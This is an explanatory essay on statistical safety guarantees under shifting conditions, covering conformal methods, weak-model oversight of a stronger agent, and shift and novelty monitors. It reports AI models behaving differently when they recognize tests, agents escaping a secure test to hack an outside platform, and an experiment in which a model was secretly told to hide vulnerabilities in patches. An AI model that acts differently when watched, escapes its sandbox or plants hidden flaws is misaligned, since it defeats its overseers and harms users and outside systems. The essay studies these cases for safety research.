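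Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Tests can also overstate harmful behaviour, because a model that believes an environment is simulated may take harmful actions that it would avoid in real use. The UK AI Security Institute raises this possibility for Astra, which attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises.

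Exchangeability has to hold for whole trials, including what the model does, so matching the test prompts to those in use isn't enough. The model couldn't tell a test from real work if everything it saw had the same distribution in both, but it may also see file dates, tool results and other details that differ.

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those it recognizes, but misbehaves in 0.5% of the runs it believes are real. Its failure rate in tests is 0.05%, so it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 of them without a failure, which would put an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.475%, nearly five times the limit. Reweighting the prompts can't correct this, just as it couldn't in Hu and Su's experiment with wrong peers.

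OpenAI matched the prompts almost exactly by replaying 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks. For each task, Astra received the original conversation and wrote the next turn, using simulated tools. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although that traffic came from several models. OpenAI gives more weight to another comparison, in which a judge model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

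Replays seem much harder to recognize than Apollo's tests, but the 9.6% that Astra recognized is still large compared with the failure rate measured on replays. OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 replays, or 0.063%. If Astra would also have misbehaved in 1% of the replays it recognized, had it thought they were real, the rate would be about 0.16%. When OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor using only tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This supports the claim that Astra is an improvement, but the filter can't remove tasks that a model recognized as tests without saying so.

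### Should designers assume a shift?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that the distribution will shift. There is good evidence for a shift, since newer models are better at recognizing tests. The assumption that tests resemble actual use may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

There is less evidence that the new situations will be unprecedented. People already step in front of robots, even if they come to do it more often, and a modest margin could cover the changes seen in the robot simulations. The best example of something newer came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that similar incidents occurred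 at Anthropic. Test runs that stay inside a sealed environment contain no examples of what agents do to outside systems. Still, we can't tell from a few incidents how often such situations will arise.

The makers can test for a reaction directly, but only if they foresee it. For example, they could ask volunteers to step out in front of the robot once on every trip. The resulting collision limit would be a little above 2%, more than 20 times the original limit. It would hold however often other pedestrians learned to step out, provided they did so in the same way as the volunteers and no more than once a trip.

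## Can a guarantee do without assumptions about the data?

Asking volunteers to step in front of the robot covers only reactions that its makers foresee. *Online* methods don't need this foresight because they adjust a setting after every outcome. Their guarantees hold for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses, so they are the best counterexample to the claim that every statistical guarantee assumes a stable process.

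Guarantees that need no assumptions about the data are weaker. If a robot predicts that a pedestrian will be inside a certain circle, an adversary who knows the circle can always put the pedestrian just outside it. As *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains, no useful method can therefore guarantee that the circle will contain the pedestrian at any single step. A method can still limit the average number of misses over time.

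### Adaptive conformal inference

The best-known online method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the robot aims for at encounter $t$, so that the circle's radius is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past forecasting errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the pedestrian ends up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. After each encounter, the method sets

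$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

A miss makes the next circle larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.99 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.01 percentage points, so it takes 99 hits to offset one miss.

Suppose $\alpha_t$ starts at 1% and the robot misses the first two pedestrians. $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.01% after the first miss and to −0.98% after the second. The circle is infinite when $\alpha_t$ is below zero, so for the next 98 encounters the robot has to allow for the pedestrian being anywhere.

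The proof of the guarantee takes only a few lines. When $\alpha_t$ is below zero, the circle is infinite, so a miss is impossible and $\alpha_t$ rises. When it is above 1, the prediction set is empty, so a miss is certain and $\alpha_t$ falls. Each change is smaller than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

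Rearranging this and using the limits on $\alpha_{T+1}$ gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The argument requires no assumption about where the data come from. If $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$ are both 1% and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the average miss rate over 10,000 encounters is within one percentage point of the target. The upper limit on misses is much tighter. Because $\alpha_{T+1}$ can't fall below −0.01, the robot can miss at most 102 times, compared with a target of 100.

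Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the coverage of a version without the adjustment fell during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage, measured over two-year windows, stayed close to the target. The adaptive version also performed well on the other 11 stocks.

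A low average miss rate over two years does not rule out a month with many misses. If the robot has 4,900 encounters without a miss, $\alpha_t$ climbs to 50%, so its circles are only large enough to cover half of the past errors. An adversary could then cause 51 misses in a row before the circle became infinite, and the overall miss rate would still be only 1.03%.

### From predictions to decisions

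Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to a system's behaviour. Let $\lambda_t$ be a setting that makes the robot bolder as it increases, such as its top speed. If $\ell_t$ is the loss at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the average loss that the makers tolerate, the update is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\varepsilon-\ell_t).$$

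The decisions must be *eventually safe*. This means that there is a setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ such that, if the robot stays at or below it for $K$ steps, its average loss over those steps is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens around it. As long as the starting setting isn't far below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, the average loss after $t \ge K$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}.$$

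Suppose the makers count a loss of 1 for each trip on which the robot passes within half a metre of someone, and tolerate this on 1% of trips. The robot's top speed starts at 1.5 metres per second, and it never passes that close at 0.5 or below. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and $K$ at 1, each trip with a close pass lowers the top speed by about 0.1 metres per second, and each clean trip raises it by 0.001. At most 111 of 10,000 trips can then include a close pass.

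A safe setting always exists for prediction sets, because a set can include everything, but it may not exist for a robot. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowd of recorded pedestrians. Some planners stopped when their prediction sets left no free path, and pedestrians then sometimes ran into the robot. (Real pedestrians might have walked around it, but recorded ones can't react.)

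The target in this simulation was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the new controller, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three highest of four learning rates ($\eta$). With a planner based on adaptive conformal inference, it took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions. At the lowest learning rate, the robot's average distance with the new controller was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but it still hit someone.

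### Weaker models overseeing a stronger one

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this theory to let weaker AI models restrain a stronger agent. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each one a usefulness score $U(a)$. One of them is a cautious baseline $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Each overseer $i$ gives every action a score $q_i(a)$, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

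$$U(a)-\lambda_t\sum_i|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|.$$

Here a higher $\lambda_t$ means more caution, so $\lambda_t$ rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. The overseers' scores need to separate harmful actions from the baseline, but the overseers can disagree about which action is best.

Overman and Bayati prove that, for any sequence of situations, the average loss approaches the target or stays below it if three conditions hold. The numbers of situations and actions must be finite, the baseline action must never cause a loss, and at least one overseer must score every other action differently from the baseline.

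The guarantee is weaker when the overseers score a harmful action and the baseline almost the same. Suppose a harmful action is 0.5 points more useful than the baseline, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by a total of 0.1. Then $\lambda_t$ has to reach 5 to block the action. If it starts at zero and the step size is 0.3, as in the main experiment, the bound allows about 18 harmful actions above the target.

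In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, using different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy was given only four random files from the project for context.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
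|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method also stayed close to its target after a sudden change. When the share of thorough patches with a vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80%, the system with a 5% target let through 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for an adjustable majority vote.

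However, the overseers' judgment added little in the main experiment. Choosing one in 11 issues at random to get the most thorough patch, and giving the rest the least thorough, would also let through vulnerabilities 5% of the time. It would solve about 13.5% of the issues, about two fewer out of 300. The controller's main contribution was to find the right level of caution without knowing how often the agent cheated.

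### Meeting the target with useless predictions

A method can meet a long-run coverage target without learning anything. It can predict every possible outcome in most rounds and nothing in the rest, as Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. With a 99% target, a robot using this method would freeze for 99 of every 100 pedestrians and ignore the other one.

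Their remedy is to require the right coverage separately for each threshold the method uses and each group the designers list. The cheat then fails because its coverage is zero in the rounds with an empty prediction. The guarantee still holds against an adversary, and the groups may overlap. But the designers have to list the groups, and the permitted error in a group with $n$ encounters shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For 100 encounters with runners, that is on the order of 10 percentage points, which is too loose for a 99% target.

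*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) rules out the cheat using *regret*, the difference between a method's total loss and that of the best fixed radius in hindsight. The loss penalizes both misses and circles that are too large. In the paper's example, the cheat's regret grows by a constant amount per round on average, so a method whose average regret per round approaches zero can't be using this cheat.

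Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a method always changes its threshold by steps of the same size, its chance of covering the next outcome keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%, even with i.i.d. data. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate prevents this once the forecaster and the data stabilize, but it also makes the method slower to react to later changes.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove conditions under which a long-run guarantee makes individual predictions worse. A perfect forecaster with exactly 99% coverage at every step would have about 100 misses in 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. Adaptive conformal inference allows at most 102 misses, a limit the perfect forecaster would exceed about 40% of the time. To keep the count this close to the target, a method has to make some prediction sets too large or too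 small.

If the permitted deviation of average coverage from its target shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, a method can stay within that limit on every sequence and still approach the target coverage on i.i.d. data as fast as ordinary conformal prediction does. A limit that shrinks faster makes coverage at individual steps less accurate. Gui and colleagues propose a method that uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the number of misses would otherwise break the limit.

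### Harms that come to light late

The controller can adjust only if it receives feedback on whether each step caused harm. The robot receives feedback within two seconds on whether a pedestrian left the circle. In the patch experiment, the controller received immediate feedback on whether a chosen patch had a vulnerability, because the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities. In ordinary use, that feedback is unavailable until someone finds the vulnerability.

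Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to $D$ steps adds at most $D/(t+1)$ to the bound on the average loss after $t+1$ steps. The addition is negligible for short delays. But if harms took 72 days to discover, as the false police tip did, a fleet making 5,000 trips a day would need 360 million trips, or about 197 years, to reduce it to 0.1 percentage points.

Consistent mistakes in reporting do not average out the way random ones do. If people notice only half of all harms, the controller will hold the rate of noticed harms to 1%, but the true rate may be 2%.

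Following up every outcome can also take too many resources. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of predictions at once and must choose which to follow and for how long. Tracking fewer predictions reduces the work, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody would recognise even after following up.

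### Averages and fatal errors

A long-run average error rate is a poor measure of safety when a single error can be fatal. One death in 10,000 trips raises that rate by only 0.01 percentage points, and the robot becomes more cautious only after it has killed someone. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a filter to override a controller's unsafe actions. Because "early tasks effectively calibrate the filter for later ones", people who meet the robot during early tasks bear the risk of calibration.

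A stricter target doesn't solve this problem. Each harmless step makes the controller's setting a little riskier, so unless the makers cap it, the setting will keep getting riskier until something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a different goal, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. That chance is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, so at 99% per step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is only 37%. Most online learning aims to bring the average loss per step down to zero, but the total can still grow. For example, if a learner has made 100 errors after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, its average error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but it has made ten times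 as many errors that could be fatal.

Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* chance of catastrophe to approach that of a human mentor whom the system can ask for help. They prove this is impossible in general. In the worst case, a system that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The system can then ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and it needs help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to settings where actions have lasting effects.

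The condition about similar situations is also an assumption about the world. It fails if a glass shelter looks to the robot like open pavement, where the mentor has already told it to drive on. But it is much weaker than assuming that the city stays the same, because it allows new obstacles as long as they look new to the robot.

### What still has to stay fixed

Adaptive conformal inference and conformal decision theory do not assume that the process generating the data is closed. Their limit on the average loss still holds if new scooters arrive or pedestrians learn that the robot always yields. The robot's makers still have to set a maximum possible loss, as with any guarantee about an average. The methods are also useful only if people survive the first errors.

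The definition of harm also stays fixed, and leaving a type of harm out of it can now do more damage. If the makers count only close passes, a trip on which the robot blocks a fire engine counts as harmless, and the controller then makes the robot less cautious.

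## Can a system notice that its assumptions have failed?

The robot's makers could admit that their guarantee depends on the city staying the same, and promise to watch for changes. On this view, a conditional guarantee is good enough as long as someone checks the condition and withdraws the robots when it fails. A monitor tests the assumption itself, unlike online methods, which adjust a setting after each outcome without checking for changes.

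### Betting against exchangeability

Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman introduced a way to monitor exchangeability in 2003. A *conformal test martingale* measures the evidence against exchangeability as the capital of an imaginary gambler. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's capital in a fair game.) For the robot's forecasts of pedestrians, it works as follows:

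1. The gambler starts with £1.
2. Before each encounter, the gambler bets on how the next forecasting error will rank among all the errors so far.
3. The odds are fair if every rank is equally likely, as it is under exchangeability.
4. After the encounter, the makers work out the rank and settle the bet.
5. They raise an alarm if the capital ever reaches £100.

For example, the gambler can bet that the next error will be among the largest 1% so far, doubling the capital after a win and losing 1/99 of it after a loss. Under exchangeability, the expected change in capital is zero. If the forecasts get worse, large errors become more common and the capital tends to grow.

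*Ville's inequality* limits the false alarms. If the data are exchangeable and the gambler starts with £1, then for any $c > 1$,

$$\Pr(\text{the capital ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The chance of ever reaching £100 is therefore at most 1%. If it were 2%, a gambler who stopped on reaching £100 would finish with at least £2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with £1. This limit holds for the whole life of the service, so the makers can check the capital after every encounter without raising the risk of a false alarm.

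*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) applies the method to 9,298 handwritten digits. With the digits in their original order, the gambler's capital grew from 1 to about $4.7 \times 10^{18}$, which is overwhelming evidence that they aren't exchangeable. When Vovk shuffled them, the capital ended at 0.0142.

### Why the first surprise passes unnoticed

The monitor in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) can at most double its capital with each observation. If it starts with £1 and raises an alarm at £100, it needs at least seven observations, because six doublings give only £64. A robot that can't detect glass could therefore hit six shelters in a row without triggering the alarm.

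Vovk's version allows larger payouts, so it can react sooner, but any monitor that uses only ranks has a similar problem. Suppose that, after 3,000 encounters, the makers start raising an alarm whenever an error is larger than all the earlier ones. Under exchangeability, the largest of the first 6,000 errors is equally likely to fall in either half, so the chance of a false alarm by encounter 6,000 is 50%. The makers could follow this rule for only about 30 encounters before the chance of a false alarm reached their 1% limit.

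The delay is shorter when the change is larger. Suppose the share of errors above the old 99% threshold rises from 1% to 2%. A gambler who makes the doubling bet from the moment of the change needs about 1,200 encounters to reach £100. If the share rises to 20%, a gambler with a suitable bet needs about 11.

But changes rarely happen just as monitoring starts, and until one does, the doubling bet shrinks the gambler's capital by about 0.3% per encounter. After 30,000 normal encounters almost nothing is left, and the gambler would need about 25,000 encounters after the change to reach £100. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

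They fix this by dividing the £1 among many gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but has only a small share of the £1. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. In the robot's example, a suitable division reduces the delay from 25,000 encounters to roughly 5,000. Liu, Prinster and Orabona use a similar division that needs almost no tuning. In their tests, after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier monitors. Both papers prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit.

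These figures don't account for a further problem. Large errors after the change join the pool used for later comparisons, which makes new large errors look ordinary. One solution is to compare every new error with a fixed reference sample. The gambler then pays a small fee on each bet to allow for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

The correction for the limited number of reference errors can hide small changes. With 999 reference errors and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the method that Liu, Prinster and Orabona use lets the capital grow steadily only if the average rank shifts by more than 4.3 percentage points. Doubling the share of large errors from 1% to 2% shifts the average rank by only half a point, so this monitor would probably never detect the change. Detecting it would require about 74,000 reference errors.

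An alarm is strong evidence that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. A wet week breaks exchangeability even if the robot drives well in rain. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes. A monitor that checks the robot's pedestrian forecasts may not raise an alarm when the robot starts blocking fire engines, since those forecasts may be as accurate as before.

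Researchers have begun to use these monitors on AI systems. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a detection rate, at one setting, of 100% for classifiers built on encoders (models designed to analyse text) but only 57–77% for some built on decoders (models designed to generate it). The false-alarm rate was measured on test streams and has no proven limit over a long deployment.

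### Judging one input at a time

A martingale tests whether the stream as a whole has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes this from testing whether a single observation looks unusual. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a system learns only from familiar inputs and then tries to identify unfamiliar ones. A robot that recognized its first glass shelter as unfamiliar could stop before hitting it.

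Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method for training a detector can approach the best possible performance for every distribution as the training data grow. The simplest obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a glass shelter at dusk produces the same sensor readings as open pavement, a detector must either flag both or accept both. The better choice depends on how common the shelters are, which the familiar data don't show.

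A finite sample leaves gaps between the familiar examples, and an input in a gap could be a new kind or a familiar kind that hasn't turned up yet. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and there is no limit on how much data the learner may collect before stopping.

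They also show that detection becomes learnable if the two kinds are always at least a fixed distance apart, or if they don't overlap and the probabilities of one kind vary smoothly. These assumptions are reasonable for some problems, and may explain why detectors often do well on standard tests. But the robot's makers would need to know that everything new will look different enough to its sensors, and glass doesn't.

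*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier work, shows that for a common type of neural network, detection is learnable when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap exactly if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it helps little in practice, because even a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{616}$ possible versions. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

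Many detectors use features a classifier learned for another purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly.

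In further tests with larger image classifiers, keeping only the features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image improved detection of that kind but worsened detection of other kinds. Developers need examples of what they want to detect to choose the right features, and they have no examples of a novel event.

### A guarantee that depends on the share of unknowns

A guarantee is possible with more information. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), developers have one set of familiar examples and a second, unlabelled set that also contains some unknown kinds. An existing detector gives every example an anomaly score. Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of familiar examples with scores up to $x$, $F_m(x)$ the same share for the mixed set, and $\alpha$ the proportion of unknown kinds in the mixed set. The scores of the unknown kinds then follow

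$$F_a(x) = \frac{F_m(x) - (1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}.$$

The developers subtract the familiar part from the mixture, then set the alarm threshold so that, for example, 95% of examples of unknown kinds score above it. They don't need to know which examples these are. A poor detector causes more false alarms, but the guaranteed detection rate still holds if there is enough data.

The amount of data the theorem requires grows roughly with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the mixture that is unknown. In one example, the threshold is set to detect 95% of unknowns, and the goal is to guarantee with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90%. The theorem then requires about 7,900 examples in each set if half of the mixture is unknown, about 315,000 if 10% is unknown, and about 35 million if 1% is unknown.

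The developers also need to know $\alpha$, the unknown share of the mixture, or at least an upper limit on it. The detection guarantee still holds if they overestimate $\alpha$, as long as unknown kinds tend to get higher scores than familiar ones, but false alarms can become intolerably frequent. Suppose 1% of the mixture is unknown and the developers assume 2%. Half of what they treat as unknown is then familiar. Even with unlimited data and a detector that separates the two kinds perfectly, they would have to flag 90% of all familiar inputs to catch 95% of this supposedly unknown group. From the robot's log, the developers estimated a share of 1% for new kinds of obstacle but could prove only an upper limit of 17.8%, which is far too loose.

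The guarantee also assumes that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, so it doesn't cover a shelter that the city builds next year.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses unlabelled data to estimate an upper limit on the share of unknowns. The paper also proves that detectors without labels must miss some unknowns if they have to tolerate harmless change. Suppose that in one city the oddest-looking 1% of familiar encounters becomes about twice as common, without any new danger. In a second city, 1% of encounters involve a new hazard that looks exactly like those odd encounters. The data from the two cities are identical, so a detector that keeps false alarms to 1% in the first city can flag only 1% of encounters in either. In the second city, it therefore catches about half of the hazards.

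Letting a detector learn from its own decisions can make it worse. Balachandran tested detectors that store the inputs they judge unfamiliar and use them to judge later ones. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, familiar inputs ended up making up more than 90% of the store. Comparing new examples with a frozen reference set before admitting them prevented this.

### Provable safety with stated assumptions

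Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University and a co-author of the open-category guarantee, wrote in an online discussion about cars that provably don't cause accidents, "Safety in an open world cannot be proved." Dietterich argued that standard safety engineering handles known hazards well, but that a car must also detect when its perception is unreliable. Detecting novelty requires a representation that separates the unknown from the known. Once a system has one, existing statistical methods are sufficient, but Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee the representation. The best available approach is to capture all the known variety of the world, for example with large vision models trained on very broad collections of images.

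The proposal's author agreed with the general claim but replied that it didn't refute a narrower one. Engineers can prove that a program is free of certain technical flaws, even though a criminal might still trick an employee into revealing a password. Demanding a solution to both problems at once would delay progress on the one people can solve.

Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that follows if the stated assumptions hold. Researchers could measure progress by how much they shrink those assumptions. The author liked the idea and renamed the proposal accordingly.

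The password analogy is only partly convincing. Security engineers know about deceptive phone calls and can train staff to resist them, whereas the makers can't prepare in the same way for an obstacle that nobody has thought of. But Dietterich's argument applies only where safety depends on recognizing the unfamiliar. If a robot is too light and slow for its impact to injure anyone, it can fail to recognize glass and hit it without injuring people. Replacing a list of obstacles with a maximum speed, as in the proof for moving obstacles, also shrinks the assumptions, as Dietterich proposed.

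### What happens after the alarm

Monitoring can limit how long a system keeps running after its guarantee has failed. Instead of testing exchangeability, the makers can let the gambler bet directly against the claim that each trip has at most a one in 1,000 chance of a collision. Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, and harmless changes such as a wet week no longer count against the claim.

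The table shows roughly how long the alarm takes to go off if the gambler starts with £1 at the moment of the change and correctly guesses the new collision rate. Real delays would usually be longer.

| New collision rate | Trips before the alarm | Collisions in those trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 11,900 | 24 |
| 1 in 100 | 330 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 1 |

A fleet making 5,000 trips a day would take more than two days to detect a doubling of its collision rate. Stopping after 24 collisions is much better than continuing for a year if the robots only scratch bumpers, but even the bottom row would be unacceptable if each collision killed someone.

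Near misses can give an earlier warning. If each trip passes 50 pedestrians and the encounters are independent, 24 trips provide the 1,200 encounters needed to detect a doubling of large forecasting errors. Tracking these errors helps detect dangers that also make the forecasts worse, but a glass shelter doesn't affect the forecasts.

A system that raises an alarm also needs a *safe state*, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm. A delivery robot can often stop at the edge of the pavement, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. The fallback itself can be dangerous. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software made it pull over after the impact, and Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco while they waited for help.

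Stopping is safe only if certain assumptions about the surroundings hold, though these are usually simpler than the assumptions needed for driving. An alarm about a shared fault could also stop every robot at once, leaving some of them blocking fire engines.

Someone also has to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. In the same discussion, Dietterich recommended Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organization has to maintain by investigating anomalies and near misses and then changing the design. Dietterich said the biggest threat to this work is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover. For example, the robots' makers could lay off everyone who knows how to respond to the alarms while the monitor itself keeps working for years.
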